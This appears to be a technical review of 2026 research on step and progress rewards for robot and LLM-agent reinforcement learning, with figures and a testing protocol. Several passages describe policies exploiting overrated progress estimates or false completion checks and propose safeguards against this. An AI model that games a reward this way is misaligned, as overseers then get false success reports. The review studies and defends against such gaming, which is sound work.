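### Simulators that know where the objects are

Robot simulators such as Meta-World and ManiSkill simulate physics and continuous movement, but they track the position of every object. A program can therefore reward the gripper for moving closer to a cup and check the cup's height to see whether the robot has lifted it.

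*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi et al., 2026) uses this information to build rewards automatically. A language model divides each task into steps and writes a small reward program for each. While a step is active, the robot receives a reward equal to the change in its progress measure, plus a reward for maintaining conditions such as a firm grasp. When the robot completes the step, it receives a single bonus and the next program becomes active.

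To test this arrangement, Zhang and colleagues ran all the step programs at once, without the bonuses. On a subset of tasks, average success was 67.8% with one program active and 42.8% with all of them active. A likely reason is that rewarding the robot for approaching the destination distracts it before it has picked anything up.

These policies also received the current step number as an input. Without it, the averages were 46.9% and 40.2%, so most of the benefit depended on this input. A text agent can usually get the step number from its transcript.

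### Estimating progress from video

On a physical robot, the main substitute for these programs is a vision-language model that estimates from camera images how much of the task is done. The simplest version uses a general model and a prompt. *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model receives the previous and current images, the task and the last estimate, and must return a percentage. The prompt contains a warning that progress can go down and an instruction to estimate conservatively when in doubt. *TOPReward* (2026) instead estimates progress from the probabilities that a model assigns to its output tokens, much as IGPO uses the probability of a gold answer.

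Other designers train a model for the purpose, usually with labels based on time. Zhai and colleagues take two frames from a video of a successful attempt and use the share of the remaining time that passes between them as the label. For frames 40 and 70 of a 100-frame video, the label is

$$\frac{70 - 40}{100 - 40} = 0.5$$

Reversing the frames gives an example of lost progress. Nearly identical frames get a label of 0, as do pairs that the program has matched with the wrong task description. This method turned more than 4,000 hours of video into training data without anyone having to judge progress, but it assumes that every later frame is closer to the goal.

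Tan and colleagues reduce the dependence on time. People mark the moments that separate the subtasks in each video, and every subtask gets an equal share of the progress, however long it takes. The model compares images from before and after a movement, taken by up to three cameras, with reference images of the start and the goal. For a new task, Tan and colleagues fine-tune the model on one demonstration.

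### From an estimate to a reward

The model's output $h$ is a fraction of the distance still to go if the robot has advanced, or of the distance already covered if it has slipped back. With $\Phi$ as the progress so far, the new estimate is

$$\Phi' = \begin{cases} \Phi + h\,(1 - \Phi) & \text{if } h \ge 0 \\ \Phi + h\,\Phi & \text{if } h < 0 \end{cases}$$

If progress is 0.6 and the model outputs +50%, the new estimate is 0.8. An output of −25% for the next movement brings it back to 0.6. Errors accumulate over successive updates, so Tan and colleagues average this chained estimate with estimates from two direct comparisons, one with the start and one with the goal. On three physical tasks, using only the chained estimate lowered success from 85.0% to 70.0%.

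The estimate then serves as a potential, and each step earns the shaping reward $\gamma \Phi' - \Phi$ on top of any reward for success. The physical experiments used $\gamma = 0.98$, so a robot that waits at a progress of 0.9 loses 0.018 per step. If the shaping reward were just the change in progress, waiting would earn zero. When Tan and colleagues removed this form of shaping, success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robot learned to reach a state that was good enough and stay there.

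To avoid having a person watch every attempt, Tan and colleagues count the task as done when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. The same model therefore supplies both the step reward and the outcome reward. If it classifies a loose block as inserted, the robot earns both rewards. The shaping theorem doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that shaping leaves the goal unchanged, even if the goal is faulty. An independent check would be safer. One of their tasks has such a check built in, since a bulb lights up when the robot completes a circuit.

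### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually measure *value-order correlation*, which is 1 if the estimated progress puts the frames of a successful video in the right order. The 8-billion-parameter model from Zhai and colleagues scored 0.92 on DROID, a collection in its training data. On three collections outside its training data, it scored 0.47, 0.17 and 0.05, rising to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.44 with one example of the task.

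A high score can be misleading, because a model that always reports a small gain would score perfectly on every successful video. Failed attempts are a better test. On a collection of successful and failed attempts, a related measure that also uses reversed videos was 0.89 for the successes and 0.44 for the failures, again with an example.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models could classify 180 attempts as successful, partly successful or failed, with 60 in each category. Their model was right 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also reached 83.9%. A smaller model from Zhai and colleagues was right 33.9% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

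If the model only has to detect success, the designer can require it to be more confident before counting an attempt as successful. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model that answered yes or no labelled too many failed attempts as successes. Counting an attempt as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors in a sample of 40 hand-labelled attempts.

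### Training with and without progress rewards

Some of the robot experiments include a comparison without the progress reward:

| Experiment | Comparison reward | Success (%) | Success with progress reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 8 physical tasks | Final success | 68.0 | 95.2 |
| Tan and colleagues, 10 simulated tasks | Final success | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, repeated physical insertion | Each insertion | 60.0 | 88.8 |
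| Xu and colleagues, 3 simulated tasks | Final success | 85.8 | 86.8 |

Tan and colleagues trained robots on physical tasks that include folding a towel, capping a pen and fitting a block onto pegs with millimetre precision. Imitating 50 demonstrations gave a success rate of only 9.8%. During reinforcement learning, a person stepped in to correct unsafe movements, so the robots did not learn from the rewards alone.

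The progress reward produced a gain of 27 points on physical robots and 1 point in simulation. One explanation is that progress rewards mainly speed up learning, which matters less when attempts are easy to run. In simulation, the robots needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of their final success rate with the progress reward, and 560 without it.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed a newer version of the progress model in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*. Their result in simulation is also consistent with faster learning, since training took 300 epochs with progress rewards and 1,000 without. But they don't report the success-only result after 300 epochs, so the size of the saving is unknown.

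The physical experiment used two Franka arms. In each trial, one arm had to fit a block onto pegs four times in a row, and each method had 20 trials. In a pilot that rewarded only the end of the whole sequence, the robot did not learn. With a reward for each insertion, 48 of 80 insertions succeeded. Adding a progress model that received only the current images and the references gave 46, no improvement over the insertion reward alone. The full model also received earlier images from the attempt and had been trained on examples of failure. With it, 71 insertions succeeded after 200 training attempts, compared with the 300 used for the insertion reward.

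Zhai and colleagues raised success from about 30% to about 90% on four physical tasks within 200 attempts, but they did not compare their progress reward with a reward for final success alone. They based each result on only 10 trials. Training with the progress reward was also unstable. If the robot went without success for a while, its policy deteriorated quickly and almost never recovered.

### When success alone is enough

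Robots can learn from final success alone if they already succeed sometimes. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses the usual outcome reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and an instruction into movements and has usually learned from demonstrations first. The success-only results in the table above come from policies with this kind of prior training.

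Training a policy from scratch is much harder. Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on 75 simulated tasks, and rewarding only final success gave an average success rate of 8.8%. Tasks with cloth or fluids were exceptions, averaging 35% and 41%. A designer whose robot never succeeds could therefore collect more demonstrations before building a step reward.

Some methods make more use of the successes that occur. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, measure how far failed attempts got by comparing them with successful ones in the same batch, so they need no outside demonstrations. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains a value function alongside the policy and reduces each action's advantage to a binary label, which the policy receives as an input. The label records whether the advantage is above a threshold, so its exact size matters less.

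### Checking steps instead of estimating progress

A vision-language model can also answer a narrower question, such as whether the robot has grasped the cup. RoboStep has a version in which such a model decides when each step is complete. These are the averages over the 75 simulated tasks:

| Reward | Average result (%) |
|---|---|
| Final success only | 8.8 |
| Five video-based progress models | 4.4 to 11.8 |
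| RoboStep, with a vision-language model checking steps | 49.0 |
| RoboStep, with simulator rules checking steps | 58.8 |
| The benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are better at checking steps than at estimating overall progress. Their comparison doesn't isolate this difference, because RoboStep's rewards within each step still use the simulator's object positions, while the progress models relied on images.

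Zhang and colleagues introduced artificial mistakes into the step checks on Meta-World and found that accepting unfinished steps reduced success more than rejecting finished ones. Success was 94.0% without errors. It fell to 21.8% when the check accepted 30% of unfinished steps, but only to 66.0% when it rejected 30% of finished steps. A wrongly rejected step can pass the next check, but a wrongly accepted one changes the reward and signals the policy to move on.

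Checking more often makes false acceptances more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of accepting an unfinished step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 19% after 4 checks and 81% after 32. In one test on Meta-World, checking every 128 movements gave a success rate of 31.4%, while checking every 16 gave 12.7%.

Policies trained in simulated copies of real scenes succeeded in 25.0% of physical trials when they received the current step number and in 16.7% when they did not. These percentages seem to come from 30 trials for each of four tasks, which would make the difference 10 successes out of 120. Both groups had trained with step rewards, so the comparison tests the policy's input, not the reward.

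### How progress estimates fail

A task can look complete on camera when it isn't. A block may rest on top of its pegs, or the gripper may hide the gap. Tan and colleagues found that general models often classified near misses as successes, and that models with one camera lost track of objects behind the arm. A wrist camera helps, and a force sensor would too.

Policies can also learn to seek out states that the model overrates. As a safeguard, Tan and colleagues compare the estimate based on the start image, $\Phi_F$, with the one based on the goal image, $\Phi_B$. The weight of an update is

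$$w = \exp\left(-\alpha \left( \frac{|\Phi_B - \Phi_F|}{(\Phi_B + \Phi_F)/2} \right)^2 \right)$$

With $\alpha = 20$, a value from their simulations, estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 give a weight of 0.91. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.8 give a weight of about 0.0001, so they have almost no effect. This check can't detect a near miss that looks finished in both comparisons.

Some tasks require the robot to undo earlier work. To get a bowl from the back of a shelf, it may have to take down a pan and put it back. Taking down the pan makes the shelf look less like the goal image, so a model that compares images may penalize a necessary step. Repeated tasks cause a similar problem, because the block and pegs look much the same before the second insertion as before the fourth. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, giving the model earlier images raised the number of successful insertions from 46 to 67.

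The opposite problem arises when something undoes completed work but the reward or policy still counts it as done. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues disturbed trained robots after the robots had completed a step. The robots recovered in 76.0% of trials when a vision-language model could move the step number back, compared with 1.5% when the number had to stay the same.

Estimators also fail on unfamiliar objects and scenes. *Yuheng* (2026) notes that older rewards, which measure the distance between numerical representations of images, get worse when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes. Newer models do too. When Tan and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on one demonstration, success on their three test tasks fell from 85.0% to 63.2%, and the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones.

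Xu and colleagues address this by training the progress model on edited videos. In some, the gripper closes on nothing or picks up the wrong object, and a frame 60% of the way through is labeled −0.6 instead of 0.6. In others, only the background or an irrelevant object changes, and the label stays at 0.6. Training on these videos raised average success in their simulated tasks from 72.2% to 80.6%. For the repeated insertions, where the objects stayed the same, it added only 4 successes out of 80.

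## Testing whether a reward design has transferred

Researchers have tested most step rewards in only one kind of environment. ADMIRE is an exception, with gains on phone tasks, shopping and household chores. TRACE's gains carried over from a fixed document collection to the live web, but that is a smaller change of task. Two methods published in August and September 2026 come closer to testing whether a reward design works when rebuilt for a new environment, because each ran on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions. Other studies test whether a trained reward model gives useful scores on a new task, or whether a trained agent performs better on one.

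### One credit rule in three environments

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a model's judgement to decide where to branch, but not to set the reward. Their method, PROVER, works on groups of eight attempts that include one to three successes:

1. A judge model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that seem to have made the difference.
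2. The software restores the states just before and just after those turns, and the policy continues eight times from each.
3. If the later state leads to success more often, the difference in success rate is the bonus for every token in the chosen turns.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. With mean-only normalisation, each success has an advantage of 0.75. If two of eight continuations succeed from the earlier state and six of eight from the later one, the chosen turns get 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt keeps 0.75.

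The method ignores negative differences, which biases the bonus upward. If the chosen turns have no effect and the policy succeeds 25% of the time from both states, the average bonus is still about 0.09 by chance. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

The baselines for PROVER were ordinary GRPO and a version of GRPO that made about as many extra attempts as PROVER made continuations. The table gives success rates for ALFWorld and WebShop, and answer accuracy for search.

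| Model and environment | GRPO (%) | GRPO with extra attempts (%) | PROVER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, ALFWorld | 84.1 | 84.1 | 90.8 |
| 2 billion, WebShop | 42.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| 2 billion, search | 35.6 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| 4 billion, ALFWorld | 93.8 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 billion, WebShop | 45.7 | 44.9 | 47.9 |
| 4 billion, search | 40.9 | 41.2 | 47.0 |

PROVER beat the better of the two baselines by 2 to 7 points in every row. The extra attempts helped GRPO only on search, so they don't explain PROVER's gain.

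A further control replaced the judge with a random choice of turns. Averaged over the three environments, the 4-billion-parameter model then scored 59.7%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 64.4% for PROVER. This control is only nearly a placebo, because a random segment still earned a bonus only if the continuations supported it. With three other judge models, the average ranged from 61.5% to 62.8%. The largest judge, GPT-5.4, did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all three environments, which may be noise. The reported variation covers three evaluation runs and doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

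Jung and colleagues used the same judge instructions and bonus weight in all three environments, and set only the turn limits, response lengths and one optimiser setting separately. The method also needs software that can restore an exact state. This is a demanding requirement, but all three environments met it. On ALFWorld, training steps took 10% longer than with GRPO, and on search they took 62% longer.

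### Step rewards from written guides

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) needed much more manual work. In its method, ADRS, the policy first attempts a task without help. A frozen copy of the policy then reads a guide to that kind of task and calculates the log-probability of every token the policy wrote. Each token's score is its log-probability minus the average for its turn. If three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.3 and −2.0, the average is −0.8 and the scores are +0.7, +0.5 and −1.2.

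These scores add up to zero in every turn, so they don't change which attempts rank highest. ADRS scales them up or down according to whether attempts to which the guided copy assigned high probability also tended to succeed. It then rescales them across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantages with a small weight. One weakness is that routine words are predictable with or without a guide, so they can score above average for reasons unrelated to the task.

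The next table shows how many percentage points ADRS gains over GRPO and over SDAR, an earlier method that uses the same kind of guide in a separate loss.

| Model | Compared with | ALFWorld | WebShop success | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | GRPO | +16.4 | +27.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GRPO | +19.5 | +13.3 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GRPO | +14.9 | +7.1 | +5.7 |
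| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | SDAR | +8.6 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | SDAR | +10.1 | +8.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | SDAR | +10.2 | −3.1 | −1.3 |

The search column uses the plain mean of the seven question sets, which is 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than the averages published for ADRS. SDAR is a better-matched baseline than GRPO, which never benefits from the guides. The gain over SDAR is consistent on ALFWorld, mixed on WebShop and close to zero on search.

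Most of the gain over GRPO on search with the two Qwen2.5 models comes from one question set, Bamboogle. Without it, the gains shrink to 2.5 and 1.3 points. The GRPO figures for Bamboogle also look odd, because the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% and GRPO training apparently reduced this to 26.4% while raising accuracy on the other six sets.

Longer training also narrows the gap. The table's results come from step 150. By step 300, GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld with the 3-billion-parameter model had risen from 75.0% to 86.7%, and the best ADRS run was at 96.1%. ADRS's lead had fallen from 19.5 to 9.4 points on ALFWorld, and from 13.3 to 5.5 points on WebShop. Much of the benefit of ADRS therefore seems to be faster learning.

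A designer who wanted to use ADRS for coding would have to repeat several choices that Zhang and colleagues made for each environment:

- They used a library of 37 general and 90 task-specific skills, based on 619 records of past attempts. They then had to match guides to tasks, using five files for household chores, four kinds of guidance for search and seven product categories for shopping.
- The weight on the token scores was 0.1 for ALFWorld, 0.02 for WebShop and 0.05 or more for search.
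- They scaled the scores over the whole batch for ALFWorld and search, but within each sequence for WebShop. The wrong choice lowered the best result by about 8 points on ALFWorld and 2 on each of the others.

In a test on search questions, ADRS weights of 0.02 to 0.1 gave 35% to 37% at step 150, but a weight of 0.005 gave 9.6%. Since ADRS turns into GRPO as the weight approaches zero, the low result is probably due more to an unstable run than to the weight. This is a reason to distrust any comparison based on one run per setting.

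### Ranking finished answers with a borrowed reward model

A reward model trained on one task can be used on another either to rank several finished attempts, so that the software keeps the best one, or to supply the reward while a policy trains. Ranking is less demanding because it leaves the agent unchanged, whereas a policy in training can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts, choosing at random among five independent attempts gives a 30% success rate. A perfect ranker would reach 83%, the probability that at least one of the five succeeds.

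Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, tested ranking only. They trained one process reward model on labelled steps from mathematics and another on code, both starting from the same 72-billion-parameter model. Each then chose among four or eight finished programs. These are averages over four benchmarks of short programming problems:

| Model writing the code | One answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Mathematics reward model (%) | Code reward model (%) |
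|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The model trained on mathematics did at least as well as the one trained on code, perhaps partly because of label quality. For mathematics, Chen and colleagues had several models check the labels and kept only the steps on which the models agreed, while the code labels came from a language model.

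In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) did the same for agents. They trained a reward model on WebShop, ALFWorld and the simulated laboratory SciWorld to predict from an attempt's current state how well it would end. The model then picked the attempt it rated highest out of five, on these tasks and six others. Most of the tasks are scored on partial progress.

| Task | In the reward model's training | One attempt | Best of five |
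|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 |
| SciWorld | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | No | 52.1 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text games) | No | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | No | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | No | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | No | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| Average, weighted by number of tasks | | 52.7 | 61.5 |

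Scores rose over the single-attempt baseline on five of the six unfamiliar tasks. Most of the gain comes from the trained reward model rather than from having five attempts to choose from, because an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge that also chose among five averaged only 52.1.

The transfer has limits. Choosing among five answers changed the score by −2.0 and +0.8 points on two sets of mathematics problems, and by +0.6 points on a set of programming problems. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned general reasoning, but a ranker with no useful information could produce similar changes.

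Even ranking can expose a reward model's errors. Xia and colleagues also built an implicit reward model from probability ratios, and its choices on the planning puzzles got worse when it had many candidates to rank. This is probably because a larger set is more likely to include an attempt that the model scores far too high.

### Training a policy with a borrowed reward model

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with an existing reward model that had learned from human preferences and scores a whole response without seeing a reference answer. They varied the reward and the training tasks independently to separate their effects, and used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in every run. The table shows some of the results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The two right-hand columns show how often a judge prefers the model's conversational answers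 to another model's.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (%) | AIME (%) | HumanEval, code (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The rows for mathematics prompts directly test a borrowed reward model. Replacing the answer check with the preference model lowered scores by 1 to 2 points on MATH500 and the harder AIME problems. On OlympiadBench, it removed almost all of the gain.

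The bottom row concerns the trained model's behaviour on other tasks. Training on chat with the reward model improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation much less, whichever reward it used.

The gains in mathematics and code may be weak evidence about either reward. All eight training set-ups raised HumanEval scores by about 20 points or more, although the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. The model reached 83.5% with only 1,000 chat prompts. This would make sense if almost any reasonable training draws out an ability the model already has. Training with a meaningless reward would have tested this, but none of the eight set-ups did so.

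These tasks were also single-turn, with one score per response. Neither Yin and colleagues nor the two ranking studies trained an agent on step scores from a model built for a different task, so that form of transfer remains the least tested.

### Agents outside their training environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with GRPO on the environments' own rewards, without adding step rewards. Their results show how well an agent's skills generalize without step rewards, and a step reward has to beat that baseline to support a claim that it helps.

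Gains from training transfer well between tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each of five environments into easy and hard. On hard tasks, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 22.6%. Training on easy tasks alone raised this to 62.4%, and training on hard tasks raised it to 67.6%. On WebShop, training on easy tasks raised success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

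Transfer to other environments was far weaker. The table shows the change in the 7-billion-parameter model's score, in points, after training in one environment. TextCraft is a crafting game based on Minecraft.

| Trained on | Same environment | Average of the other four | Best of the others | Worst of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| Search questions | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
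| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | Search, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | Search, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

On average, the agents gained 41.5 points in the environments where they trained and 3.4 elsewhere. The agent trained on search questions made the largest gain elsewhere, on shopping tasks, plausibly because it searched for the key details. The untrained agent often pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar. Xi and colleagues attribute BabyAI's poor transfer to its interface, which lists the valid actions at every turn, but they did not test this by removing the list.

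In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that agents performed worse in unseen environments as training went on. They trained agents in one of four environments at a time, tested them in the other three, and ran each experiment with three seeds. Performance may have had more room to fall because the starting models could already do some tasks in the test environments.

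Similarity between environments was a poor predictor of transfer. Training on Sokoban prepared agents for SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household chores look much more like laboratory work. Transfer tended to be better when the agent had to read more information at each step and when the task required more planning. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, so Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of information by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training, which improved transfer.

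That finding complicates tests of step rewards because some designs also give the agent extra text, such as a checklist or a draft answer, which could change transfer by itself. The comparison agent should get the same text without the reward.

Surge AI reported a more encouraging result from its own training environments. It trained a 122-billion-parameter model on office-style tasks that typically need 25 to 40 or more turns of tool use, and rewarded the model for the fraction of each task's criteria it met. With this partial credit, 82.7% of the training tasks produced some reward in four attempts, compared with only 16.8% under a pass-or-fail reward. The trained model improved by 17.3 points on tasks from the same collection that were held out of training. It also improved on three outside benchmarks, by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4.

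These gains are on tasks outside the training data, although the Toolathlon benchmark may closely resemble the training tasks, since the company's training collection has "Toolathlon" in its name. The gains don't show that partial credit in particular helped, because the model also learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and Surge AI gives no outside-benchmark results for a pass-or-fail version.

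### A protocol for testing a step reward

A designer who has rebuilt a step reward for a new task can train four versions of the agent, with the same starting model, tasks and prompts.

| Version | Reward | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Outcome only | The effect of ordinary training |
| Larger baseline | Outcome only, with more attempts | The extra computing effort |
| Step reward | Outcome plus step reward | – |
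| Placebo | Outcome plus shuffled step reward | Any effect of adding varied numbers to the update |

The larger baseline should use as much total computing time as the step-reward version, including time spent on judge calls, test runs and restoring states. In the PROVER experiments, extra attempts lowered GRPO's score in four of six cases, so the step-reward version should be compared with whichever baseline scores higher. Each version should also get the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings, because a method with its own weight and normalisation for every environment has an advantage over an untuned baseline.

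For the placebo, the program calculates the step rewards as usual and then shuffles them among the turns of the same attempt. If three searches earned 0, 0.69 and 1.61, they might receive 1.61, 0 and 0.69. The shuffle should come after any look-ahead or rescaling, so that the updates are equally large in both versions.

If the algorithm adds the step rewards into one score per attempt, this shuffle changes nothing, so the program has to exchange the totals between attempts at the same task instead. For a method like ADRS, a guide to an unrelated task would be a better placebo. In the "Dark Room" experiments, random words in an extra training loss raised success as much as meaningful text did, which is why this version is worth the effort.

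Every version needs several complete training runs, because repeated evaluations of one trained model miss most of the variation. Suppose that success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 1.9$$

and a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. Narrowing the interval to ±2 would take about 20 runs per version. A designer who can't afford that can still detect a large effect, but shouldn't claim a small one. The designer should also fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance. Liu and colleagues, for example, average the last four, which is less flattering than picking the best.

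To test the agent as well as the recipe, the designer sets aside at least two other environments before training starts, because a single one can mislead. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, the agent trained on search questions would have looked like a success if tested only on WebShop and a failure if tested only on ALFWorld.

The check for gaming uses a measure that never enters the reward, such as hidden tests or the contents of a database. A person can also grade about 50 apparent successes from each version without knowing which version produced them. If the step-reward agent passes 70% of tasks but a fifth of those passes are false, its real success rate is 56%, so a baseline that actually solves 60% is better.

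### Results that count against transfer

Before training, the designer has to choose the smallest gain that would justify the extra work. If that is 3 points, and the step reward's lead over the better baseline is 0 ± 2 points, the recipe has not transferred usefully to the new task. A lead of 1 ± 4.4 points would be inconclusive, since the true difference could be anywhere from −3.4 to +5.4 points.

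If the placebo, with its shuffled numbers, does equally well, a clear lead over both baselines is not evidence that the credit assignment helps. The designer could keep the method, but shuffled numbers would be easier to produce. If the step reward leads halfway through training but the baseline later catches up, the only benefit is faster learning.

Testing a borrowed reward model requires another training run that uses a reward model built for the new task. A borrowed model that ranks finished attempts well is worth trying in training, but if its scores rise during training and independently measured success does not, the claim that it can train an agent fails.

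The claim about the agent depends on a different comparison, between the step-reward agent and the baseline outside the training environment. Suppose the baseline agent improves from 50% to 70% in its training environment and from 30% to 34% elsewhere, while the step-reward agent reaches 76% in training and 33% elsewhere. If the differences are reliable, the step reward helps in the training environment but gives no advantage elsewhere, because the agent gains 3 points there and ordinary training would have given it 4.
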